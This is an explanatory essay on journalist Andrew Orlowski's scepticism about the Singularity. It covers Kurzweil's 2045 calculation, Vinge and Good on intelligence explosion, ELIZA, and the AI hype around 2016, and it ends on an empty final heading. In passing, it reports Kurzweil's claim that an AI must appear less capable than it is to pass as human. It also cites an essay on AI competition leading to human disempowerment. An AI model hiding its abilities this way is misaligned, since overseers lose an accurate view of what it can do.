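# Andrew Orlowski's scepticism about the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil and strong AI in his years at The Register

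## Who is Andrew Orlowski, and what did believers in the Singularity claim?

Andrew Orlowski (born 1966) is a British journalist and a long-standing critic of techno-utopianism, the belief that technology by itself will bring about a much better society. He wrote for The Register, a London technology news site, for 19 years, and began writing for The Daily Telegraph in 2019. He has criticised the idea of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the idea's main popularisers, expects it in 2045. Orlowski dismissed it in 2010 as a lifeboat for the rich, and he later wrote about ChatGPT and the fear of an AI catastrophe in columns for the Telegraph and the online magazine Spiked.

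### From programming to The Register

Orlowski worked as a programmer in the early 1990s before becoming a journalist. He started an investigative newspaper called Badpress in Manchester and covered computing for the satirical magazine Private Eye. In his farewell column of May 2019, *Veteran vulture Andrew Orlowski is offski after 19 years at The Register*, he put his output at over 6,000 stories. He spent the first seven of those 19 years in San Francisco and the rest in London. In *About Andrew*, a page on his website, Orlowski (2025) writes that the San Francisco posting ended in 2006 and recalls a staff that grew from four to more than forty. He therefore reported from Silicon Valley through the dot-com crash and the rise of Google, and left San Francisco at about the time Kurzweil's best-known book came out.

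The Register has a vulture for a mascot and "Biting the hand that feeds IT" for a motto, and its writers mock the people and companies they cover. In *Malcolm Gladwell's dumb, dumb world*, Bennett quotes with evident pleasure a piece in which Orlowski called the popular author "a walking Readers Digest 2.0". The writers also mocked themselves. In his farewell, Orlowski wrote that the grandly named San Francisco Bureau was for a while two men on a sofa in a strip bar, trying to catch a colleague's Wi-Fi. This style matters when reading his remarks on the Singularity, because an insult in The Register was often house style rather than the conclusion of an argument.

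The jokes have a consistent theme, though. Orlowski says on his website that in his writing he asks "why do we make machines magical", and why people insist on seeing humans as faulty machines. His research into what he calls techno-utopian cults contributed to Adam Curtis's 2011 BBC series *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, on which he was associate producer. By his own account, he also took an early "short position" on artificial intelligence, an investor's term for a bet that a price will fall, though he admits on the same page that not all his predictions were good.

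### The Singularity before Kurzweil

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. According to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, only faster.

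The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in the 1960s. A machine that far outdid every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

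Vinge adopted Good's mechanism and gave it a new date. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend.

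Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Once it existed, "our models must be discarded", since people cannot foresee what minds better than theirs will do. He also explained how he might be wrong. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Engineers might then fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever become self-aware. He also thought that powerful hardware would not be enough. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the power of the brain.

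In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) kept to his earlier timetable and still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. By then he was used to journalists asking whether the idea was a "Rapture of the Nerds", a religious apocalypse in technical language. He agreed that there were religious analogies "in all directions", and attributed them to technology having reached the deepest questions about mind.

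### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that the Singularity would follow in 2045. The sign of human-level intelligence would be a computer that passes the Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with the computer and a person cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil has bet that a computer will do this by 2029.

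Kurzweil's Singularity is broader than Vinge's. The book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Machines would redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, as in Good's argument, but people would merge with them instead of being left behind. Robots the size of blood cells would repair the body and link the brain to computers, and people would live as long as they wanted. Kurzweil called the period "neither utopian nor dystopian", and he warned that terrorists could use the same biotechnology to engineer a virus. Still, he expected technology to overcome disease, pollution and poverty, so his ideas naturally interested Orlowski, a critic of techno-utopianism. Kurzweil used the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought through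 what it means for their own life.

### How he arrived at 2045

The date comes from a multiplication. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from Kurzweil's book. The version below adds the figure for a single brain from his appendix and gives computing power in calculations per second.

1. Reproducing what all the regions of one human brain do takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, therefore amount to 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶.
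2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷.
3. The world spent more than $10¹¹ (a hundred billion dollars) a year on computation when Kurzweil wrote, and will spend $10¹² (a trillion) a year by 2030.
4. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers will add at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶. That equals all living human brains put together.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new computers will then add 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains today.

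Kurzweil reserved the term "Singularity" for a billionfold expansion of intelligence. He thought the expansion by the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to qualify.

The climb from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ needs about thirty doublings. Kurzweil put the doubling time for information technology at roughly a year, which would take thirty years and place the Singularity in the early 2060s. To get there by 2045 the doubling time has to shrink to about six months. He believed that it would, and the book's appendix, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, explains why. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then added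 that the resources going into computation also grow exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself climb: a "double exponential". Fitted to twentieth-century machines, his curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The formula gives one brain for $1,000 in about 2023 and the whole human race for $1,000 in about 2049.

That is four years later than 2045, and Kurzweil's figures are inconsistent elsewhere too. He also expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a hundred times the figure in the second step. These inconsistencies do little harm to his argument, because the curve is so steep that even large errors change the dates only slightly. Kurzweil concedes in the appendix that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second per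 brain instead of 10¹⁶, but putting that thousandfold increase into the formula delays the 2049 milestone by only about six years. The argument's strength is that, if the hardware trend holds, he can be badly wrong about how much computing a brain requires and still be roughly right about when the hardware will arrive.

The name "Singularity" is a metaphor. Some growth equations reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, but Kurzweil doubted that finite matter and energy could hold infinite knowledge. The growth rates he predicted stay finite and only look vertical to an unenhanced human.

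### From hardware to intelligence

The figures for price and spending extrapolate hardware trends. In his 2005 review of the book, reprinted as *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) likewise took Moore's law to be the key to Kurzweil's case for AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil replied that his trend is broader and older than Moore's law, going back a century through transistors and relays.

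The argument is weakest where it converts calculations per second into intelligence, because the multiplication doesn't account for software. A warehouse of computers performing 10²⁶ calculations per second can't match a human mind without a suitable program, and the claim that each year's machines will be a billion times more powerful than human intelligence holds only if such programs exist. AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil himself as writing that hardware capacity "is necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence matters even more.

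He expected to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of the databases of results were both doubling every year. Researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions and turned new data into models quickly. He concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s, and that engineers would then use the brain's methods to build machines with the same abilities. This extrapolation is much shakier than the one for the price of computing, because sharper scans are not the same as understanding, which no one has a unit to measure. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measured the growth of software in years against the growth of hardware, so his argument does not establish that the programs would be ready on time. It also notes that machines' advantages in areas such as accuracy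 do not make them better overall.

AI Impacts also questions Kurzweil's threshold. If new computers equal to all of humanity's brains would not transform the world in the early 2030s, it is unclear why a billion times as much computing power is the right amount. The billionfold level might serve as a date by which something disruptive should already have happened, but the forecast that it will happen in 2045 depends heavily on the threshold Kurzweil chose.

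### Two meanings of strong AI

Kurzweil used the term "strong AI" for human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that can do everything a person can do. Philosophers use the term differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher John Searle used it for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is only a useful tool for studying the mind.

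Searle used a thought experiment to argue against strong AI in his sense of the term. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but the person inside doesn't understand the symbols. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule, which is all a program does, is not enough for understanding.

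A machine could be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense and still fail Searle's test. Vinge listed Searle's argument among the reasons the Singularity might never come, but that seems to give the argument too much weight. Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that can design better machines, whether or not they understand anything. So a sceptic who wants to cast doubt on Kurzweil's dates has to show that machines will lack some ability, and doubting that computers have minds doesn't show that.

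### The idea gains standing in Silicon Valley

Within a few years of Kurzweil's book, the Singularity had institutional support. Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University in 2008, according to Fortune (2017), and it launched in February 2009 with backing from Google and NASA. Despite its name, it was a school for futurists, with courses on biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, at a NASA research centre near Google's headquarters. Science|Business' *The Singularity University is launched with backing from NASA and Google* (2009) took this backing as a sign of "growing mainstream acceptance" of Kurzweil's view that AI would outstrip people before mid-century.

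In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering. In a statement to the news agency AFP, Peter Norvig, Google's research director, praised his "ambitious, long-term thinking" (*Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google*, 2012). Norvig also mentioned Kurzweil's approach to problems and his inventions, including a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people. These remarks expressed respect for Kurzweil as an engineer but did not endorse his prediction that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

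In 2024 Kurzweil told the American radio programme Science Friday that he was sticking with his dates of 2029 and 2045, though a machine would probably pass the Turing test sooner. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in July that the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, believed the moment had arrived. An expert in the same article said that a recent security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, did not prove it. The article uses "singularity" to mean AI that surpasses humans. That threshold is close to Vinge's and much lower than Kurzweil's, and the claimed date falls within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

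## Why did he call the Singularity a lifeboat for the rich?

In June 2010 a long New York Times article on Kurzweil and the Singularity movement quoted Orlowski as a critic. He described the Singularity as "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship", and "not the great vision for society that Lenin had or Milton Friedman might have".

Those two sentences are his best-documented comment on the Singularity from his years at The Register. Little else is on record, and no Register article has surfaced in which he argues at length against Kurzweil by name. His reasons therefore have to be inferred partly from what he wrote about related subjects, mainly Wikipedia and the web.

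Orlowski was claiming that the Singularity has no programme for society and that its benefits will go to a few rich people, who will leave everyone else behind. Neither claim is about whether machines will surpass humans. If anything, calling it a lifeboat implies that they might, since the rich could escape only if the technology worked.

### A vision without politics

Lenin wanted a revolutionary party to seize the state and take industry out of private hands, while Milton Friedman, the American free-market economist, wanted the state to withdraw from most of economic life. Both could say who should hold power and how to bring that about. Orlowski was right that Kurzweil doesn't meet this demanding standard.

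Believers in the Singularity did have an interest in society. When Kurzweil and his co-founders announced Singularity University, they said they wanted to solve "humanity's grandest challenges", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). Kurzweil also expected technology to end poverty and disease. But almost anyone would welcome these results, and Lenin and Friedman promised good results too. Kurzweil has much less to say about institutions.

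Fourteen years after Orlowski, The New Republic made much the same complaint in *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The review found an "anti-politics" running through the book. The reviewer thought Kurzweil was hardly troubled that the states and individuals who pay for the technology might use it to entrench their own power. Kurzweil regards the inequality and lost jobs along the way as temporary. He writes that once energy is cheap and robots can make most things, fighting over goods will look as silly as fighting over a PDF does now.

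This does answer Orlowski, because questions of distribution matter less if almost everything is nearly free. But it depends on the abundance arriving and on nobody being able to restrict access to it. Kurzweil's own timetable also puts about twenty years of upheaval first, and for those years he offers mostly reassurance. When the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed him on AI-powered surveillance, Kurzweil muttered something about imperfections in the way companies make phones.

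Orlowski's first claim therefore holds up well against Kurzweil, but less well against some of today's believers. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that the head of OpenAI now places humanity "on the eve of the singularity". In the same interview, Altman said that governments would have to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and how far and how fast it may improve itself. This is only a sketch of a policy, but it does address a question about power.

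### Who gets into the lifeboat?

In an online discussion of the Times article, one reader quickly called the claim about the rich unsubstantiated and added that Orlowski's whole approach was to criticise anything new or weird-seeming. His temperament has no bearing on who would benefit from the Singularity. The complaint about evidence is fair if judged by the quotation alone, but newspapers seldom print the reasoning behind a critic's most quotable line.

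There was a little evidence for the lifeboat claim in 2010. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan attacked the Times article as credulous and repeated its report that executives and investors were jockeying for places on Singularity University courses that cost as much as $25,000. The fee limited who could attend the school, but it is very weak evidence about who would get the technology, which Kurzweil expects to spread as widely as the smartphone has.

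The writer Douglas Rushkoff later told a story that closely fits Orlowski's image. Five very rich men from the upper reaches of the hedge-fund world met him before what he expected to be a talk about the future of technology. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis, and whether Google was really building Kurzweil a home for his brain. So some rich people did think about the future as a matter of personal escape, but the views of five hedge-fund men can't be taken as those of the Singularity movement.

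Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes a better argument for Orlowski's claim, one that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. After the Singularity, AI does all the work, including founding companies, so nobody can rise by having a good idea or a good job. Everyone has access to roughly equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same rate of return. A family that starts with a thousand times its neighbour's wealth will therefore always have a thousand times as much. Starting wealth might also become much more unequal in the years just before the Singularity, because shares in AI companies could rise enormously compared with everything else.

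This would be a frozen society, which isn't quite the same as a lifeboat. If the economy grows fast enough, a household with modest savings could become far richer than it is today, even if its share of total wealth stays tiny. The people in real trouble would be those who have no capital and whose labour no longer earns anything. Whether they can get by depends on taxes and welfare, and so on the politics that Orlowski found missing.

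Orlowski may also have been too optimistic in supposing that the lifeboat would save the rich. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) considers whether people could live as rentiers, contributing almost nothing to an AI economy but collecting its profits because they own it. The essay accepts that this is possible, and perhaps the nearest thing to a good Singularity from a purely human point of view. But it denies that competition between AIs would produce this outcome by default, even if humans owned everything at the start.

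His second claim thus describes a serious possibility, but he asserted it and did not argue for it.

### Cults, salvation and William Playfair

By 2010 Orlowski had spent years treating technological enthusiasms as forms of faith, though the lifeboat remark itself contains no religious language. In 2004 he approvingly quoted a reader who had called Wikipedia's supporters "the Khmer Rouge in diapers". The following year Bill Thompson wrote for the BBC that Orlowski was scathing about Wikipedia and dismissed it as a cult-like organisation where faith won out over reason.

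The same theme runs through his work with the documentary maker Adam Curtis. In *Adam Curtis*, Orlowski (2007) interviewed him about the BBC, and in the introduction he described television executives as turning to "user generated content" for salvation. Most of the argument in the interview comes from Curtis, who thought that a media class that no longer understood the world had embraced the internet's utopians because they relieved it of responsibility. Orlowski's own contribution was to ask who on earth would want to be "a node in the hive mind".

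Curtis's 2011 series *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* returned to that question. Introducing a second interview, published in The Register as *Adam Curtis*, Orlowski wrote that he had spent three years exploring the series' ideas with Curtis, particularly web utopianism and ecology. Two of the three programmes dealt with what it means to be human and the popular notions that a person is a node in a network or a robot for genes. Curtis told him that people who apply systems theory to society "can't deal with power". He said they imagine a world of equal, connected nodes, and that their naivety is useful to those who already have power.

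Orlowski's introduction does not mention the Singularity, but the timing suggests a connection, because he made the lifeboat remark in the middle of those three years. He told the Times much the same thing about the Singularity that Curtis said about the web: its believers have a theory of machines but not of power, and the powerful benefit from it.

He came back to the theme in 2015 at the Barbican in London, on a panel called "Is Technology Limiting Our Humanity?". *Andrew Orlowski speaks!* (2016), a post on a friend's blog, quotes from his talk. He spoke about William Playfair, an embezzler and blackmailer who invented the pie, line and bar charts. According to Orlowski, Playfair would kidnap farmers until they told him how many sheep they had. Playfair stressed how confusing the times were and how sharply they had broken with the past, then "advanced himself as a guru with new methods"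 who could make sense of it all. The quoted passages don't name Kurzweil, but the description seems to fit him, since he also announces a break in history and explains it with graphs.

Other writers also compared the Singularity to religion. In Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow credited the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" to Ken MacLeod, another science-fiction writer, and thought it apt. Horgan wrote of a Singularity "cult" and called the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, a revival meeting. Appleyard's *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence* (2014) described a "geek religion" in Silicon Valley. Kurzweil has sometimes encouraged the comparison. Asked whether God exists, he once replied "Not yet", according to Resilience's *Ray Kurzweil, Evangelist of Techno-Immortality* (2024).

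Scholars have made the case with less mockery. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argues that such beliefs derive from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought, in which a corrupt world ends and the saved go on to a perfect one. The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026) describes Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as building "techno-religious theodicies". A theodicy explains why a good God permits suffering, and in this version technology will heal the suffering. The essay also reports that a Silicon Valley programmer who called himself "Reason" said everybody who wanted to become a god would become one.

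### What the resemblance can show

None of this makes the Singularity less likely. A belief can descend from the Book of Revelation, attract cranks and comfort people who are afraid of dying, and still be true. Playfair is a poor example for anyone arguing otherwise, since he was a crook and the bar chart he invented still works well.

Religious behaviour is weak evidence too. Around 2010 one Facebook group asked its members to send "SINGULARITY MESSAGES" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of every month. This looks ridiculous, but as another reader pointed out in the discussion of the Times article, someone who was very sure the event was coming, and who thought publicity would make it safer, would have good reason to act like a missionary.

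The comparison can weaken the believers' testimony, because people's confidence that something is true counts for less when they strongly wish it to be. Horgan used religion in this way. The Times had implied that so many clever and successful people could not be wrong about the Singularity. He answered that he also knew clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, whose faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

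He used science to challenge the forecast itself. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent the past decade or two finding deeper and deeper levels of complexity. Ten years after its first draft, the human genome had led to few medical advances. This is a much better kind of objection than "cult", because it gives a reason the forecast might fail.

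### Kurzweil's 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil gave dates for his predictions, so they can be checked. In 1999 he first predicted that a machine would pass a basic Turing test by 2029, which many people thought preposterous, according to The New Republic. In his 2024 book he wrote that the prediction had not been preposterous enough, because an AI already had to appear less capable than it was to pass as human. On this version of the forecast, he looks, if anything, too cautious.

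He has also made a much stronger prediction for the same year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares only its title with Curtis's series, quotes his forecast that machines will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Three years remain, and the gap has narrowed quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 74.2% using tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best score was 8% when the test's makers published it in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the model solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and taking 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

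Few humans can do any of that, but "everything that any human being can do" includes much that no exam covers, such as nursing a patient or fixing a roof. Anthropic describes substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that is still some way from a robot that can do both jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the management professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is now the usual name for strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, and "jagged" means that the model is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder.

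People disagree widely about the next step, partly because, as Sanders notes, "Singularity" has no agreed threshold. In July Altman reportedly thought it had arrived, but by December he was putting it just ahead. Quiggin wrote in October that superhuman AI is twenty years away, "like fusion power", which always seems to be twenty years away. He and Kurzweil may both be right, because Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is for human-level machines. That date now seems reasonable for intellectual work, but it still looks early for everything a person can do, including physical work.

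This counts against those who dismissed the forecast as a fantasy, though Horgan's objection has held up better than his conclusion. He doubted that anyone would soon reverse-engineer the brain, but building programs like ChatGPT didn't require that. They grew out of designs for artificial neural networks from the 1950s and 1960s, which borrow a general idea from the brain without copying its wiring. Kurzweil seems to have come close to the right date by a route he didn't expect. None of this affects Orlowski's remark, which contained no forecast, and the question of who benefits is more pressing if the machines arrive on time.

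If Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 proved right, that would not mean his forecast for 2045 would too. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. The 2045 forecast also requires people to merge with machines, and he has become vaguer about this. He predicted a billionfold expansion in his 2005 book, but a "many millions-fold" one in his 2024 book. In the 2024 book he also expects researchers to spend the next two decades working out how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be.

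## Why did he doubt machine intelligence, and how have his doubts fared?

Orlowski's doubts about machine intelligence itself predate the lifeboat remark. In *The Emperor's New AI*, a September 2006 Register column, he wrote that "intelligent" computers were a pipe-dream. Science programmes of the early 1970s had promised thinking machines by the end of the century, and Japan had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Fifth Generation, a national AI project, with nothing to show for it. He saw no reason to trust the latest promises.

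### Joan and ELIZA

Those promises came from Rollo Carpenter, whose chatbot Joan had won an annual prize for the most humanlike software. Carpenter predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2016. Orlowski thought the test was worthless because sounding human is no sign of intelligence, and Joan didn't impress him anyway. When a judge asked whether a triangle could have more than 180 degrees, Joan answered "Probably not" and added that you can change your opinion but not your constitution. When the judge objected that this was a matter of physics and maths, Joan replied that a five-ounce bird could not carry a one-pound coconut.

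Joan worked from a store of five million snippets of conversation, and Orlowski thought it used them mainly to change the subject. He compared Joan with ELIZA, an even simpler chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA played a psychotherapist who reflects the patient's words back. It looked for a keyword in the user's text, replaced words such as "my" with "your", and returned the sentence as a question. In an example from Beyond Noise, a user who typed "I'm feeling depressed" got the reply "Why are you feeling depressed?", although ELIZA contained no information about depression or any other subject. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase.

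People loved talking to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot. According to Beyond Noise, Weizenbaum had meant to show how superficial human conversation can be. Orlowski wrote that the public's fascination horrified Weizenbaum, who spent much of the rest of his life urging scientists to develop a sense of social responsibility.

ELIZA supports the idea that people project minds onto machines, because the program was so simple that any understanding users found in it must have come from them. Orlowski drew this conclusion in 2006, when he attributed the media's interest in talking computers to "our own anthropomorphic tendencies", the same habit that leads people to see faces in wardrobes and cheese toasties.

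The best-known remarks on machine intelligence under Orlowski's byline are Adam Curtis's, from an October 2016 interview for The Register about Curtis's new film, *Hypernormalisation*. Curtis called ELIZA a parody and said that a lot of AI is "an imaginative projection onto machines". He also made an argument that Orlowski hadn't. He thought people felt secure when a machine reflected them back to themselves, and he saw ELIZA as an early image of social networks that supply their users with people just like them.

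ELIZA shows that people's impressions are a poor way to detect intelligence, but not that every machine which seems intelligent is another ELIZA. To test a particular machine, someone has to set it a task on which charm doesn't help, as the judge did by asking Joan about triangles. Later machines do well on such tasks. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to pass a checking program, which charm could not influence.

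### Displacement anxiety and the hurried GP

Orlowski made his fullest argument about AI and work in his 2015 Barbican talk, which also discussed William Playfair. He published the half on AI and work in The Register in February 2016 as *Terrified robots will take middle class jobs?*. He observed that the "chattering classes" hadn't minded when machines replaced unskilled workers and then skilled ones, and became alarmed only when machines seemed to threaten their own jobs.

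He called this alarm "displacement anxiety", meaning that people worry about a problem that isn't real, or isn't the most pressing, to avoid one that is. In his reading of the AI literature, he found no support for the idea that robots would take middle-class jobs by being better at judgement or creativity, and he dismissed it as a fantasy. He argued that the professions were avoiding a problem of their own making, having spent years giving up their independent judgement.

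Orlowski's example was the GP, the family doctor whom British patients normally see first. He claimed that a French GP never gives a patient less than an hour, while a British visit is measured in seconds. He was exaggerating, since a British appointment usually lasts about ten minutes, but the picture is familiar. The doctor rarely looks up from a computer showing what Orlowski called the NHS version of Wikipedia. He argued that anyone could learn the procedure without much study, so these doctors were "already mechanical". He also had a personal grievance, because after he cut down from 25 cigarettes a day to three, his GP started warning him about vaping instead of being pleased.

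He thought journalism had gone the same way. Editors looked at which hashtags were popular, ordered articles to match, and shaped them to get picked up by the algorithms of Google and Facebook. Software placed the advertisements beside the articles, and other software clicked on them. In his view, the relationship between writer and reader had become one between robots, and the logical next step was to remove the human in the middle. Politicians had learned to treat voters as objects that respond predictably to the right stimulus. He concluded that all these people had "automated themselves" and so could hardly blame automation.

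This is a sharp description, but it's a little unfair to doctors. A GP who follows written guidance may have given up some judgement, but may also be avoiding mistakes they would make without it.

The larger difficulty is that removing judgement from a profession makes it easier to automate. If a GP's work is already mechanical, a machine doesn't need wisdom to take it over. Orlowski saw this in journalism, where he said the logic favoured removing the human. He denied that machines would win by having better judgement, but a reporter can lose a job to a mediocre program, so his own evidence gives the middle classes good reason to worry about their jobs.

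### Making ourselves dumb

Orlowski took a key step of the talk's argument from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that computers seem intelligent only once people have made themselves dumb. Lanier's 1990s essay *Agents of Alienation* had made this point about "intelligent agents", programs that were meant to learn a user's tastes and choose the news for them.

In Lanier's account, a person starts by deferring to a program because its makers call it smart. They gradually come to think of the program as like a person, and then of themselves as like the program. Finally they limit themselves to the categories the software can handle, and forget what they have lost. His example was the Newton, an early Apple handheld computer, whose users contorted themselves to take down simple notes and so helped it look clever.

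Lanier used the same idea against the Turing test, which relies on a human judge. If judges begin to mistake programs for people, the programs may have become smarter or the judges may have become worse at telling the difference, and he thought the test could not distinguish between the two. The Fortnightly Review (2010) quotes him making the point again in a later book, that people "degrade themselves in order to make machines seem smart all the time".

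Lanier's point is a very good criticism of the Turing test, and it fits much of what Orlowski saw in surgeries and newsrooms. But it is a reason to distrust only the evidence for machine intelligence that rests on human impressions. A Go player doesn't lose to a computer because spectators have lowered their standards, and a faulty program will crash however much its user admires the machine that wrote it.

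### Was AI the fake news of 2016?

Orlowski returned to the subject in a column looking back on the year, *"Artificial Intelligence" was 2016's fake news*. He argued that AI had replaced no jobs in 2016, that no breakthrough explained the amount of coverage, and that the real gains were narrow. A blogger who reposted part of the column introduced it with their own opinion that AI will "probably never" replace human intelligence. Orlowski's three claims concern only 2016, and a person could accept them all and still expect thinking machines by 2030.

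AI received a lot of coverage, and the Fortune headline of 30 December 2016, *2017 Will Be the Year of AI* (Lashinsky, 2016), was typical. In October 2017, Orlowski told a House of Lords inquiry where he thought such stories came from. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records him saying that journalists had been "very complicit" in creating a fantasy world. He said that, in his experience, the technology industry nearly always pushed its own stories, but this one had begun with opinion formers who wanted to talk about employment.

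The two journalists who appeared with him gave the industry more of the blame. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times said companies had relabelled their data analysis as AI because it sounded sexier. She added that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC had an inbox full of AI announcements, and five years earlier it had been full of "big data". Their accounts support Orlowski's suspicion that the amount of coverage was a poor guide to progress in research.

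Still, laboratory research had progressed. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its win began the boom in deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Communications of the ACM describes Go as a much greater computational challenge than chess, and says neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another during the 2010s.

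Orlowski was wrong if he meant that nothing important had happened. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so he was right that the gains were narrow, and he has a better case if he meant that nothing had happened to justify articles about robots taking everyone's jobs. Within a year he told the Lords that machine learning was "the one big innovation of the last five years", which suggests he had softened his view.

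By then researchers at Google had already published a bigger one, the transformer, in June 2017. It is a neural network design that processes all the words in a passage together and learns which words are relevant to which others. This made it practical to train a single program on vast amounts of text, and the large language models behind ChatGPT use it. Few people outside the field noticed, so Fortune's headline proved more accurate than most of the hype around it. Orlowski was right in 2016 that AI was narrow, but that stayed true for only a few more years.

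In his 2006 column, Orlowski complained that neural networks had been neglected. He blamed Marvin Minsky of MIT, whose lab worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write out rules for manipulating symbols. Minsky's publicity had won the grants, he wrote, "while neural networks starved". Communications of the ACM is also critical of the symbolic approach, and says that its most ambitious project of the 1980s mostly served to show its limits. Orlowski hoped that brain-inspired research would forget about conversation and produce more reliable computers, but neural networks instead led to the talking computers he had mocked.

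His claim about jobs is harder to test, because it is hard to prove that AI replaced nobody in a whole year. Evidence from the British economy at the time supports his claim. If machines had been replacing many workers, output per worker should have been rising quickly, but O'Connor told the Lords in 2017 that British productivity was terrible. She also warned that the benefits of a new technology can take time to appear.

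Even Lanier supplies some evidence against him. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) described what automatic translation was doing to translators. The software matched phrases in a new document with millions of examples of human translation, and it needed fresh examples every day because slang and current events kept changing. Translators were therefore still necessary, but nobody paid them for the examples, and their pay and prospects were declining severely. So AI could harm a profession before 2016 without making it obsolete, and a count of the jobs AI had replaced would have missed that harm.

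### A forecast for the House of Lords

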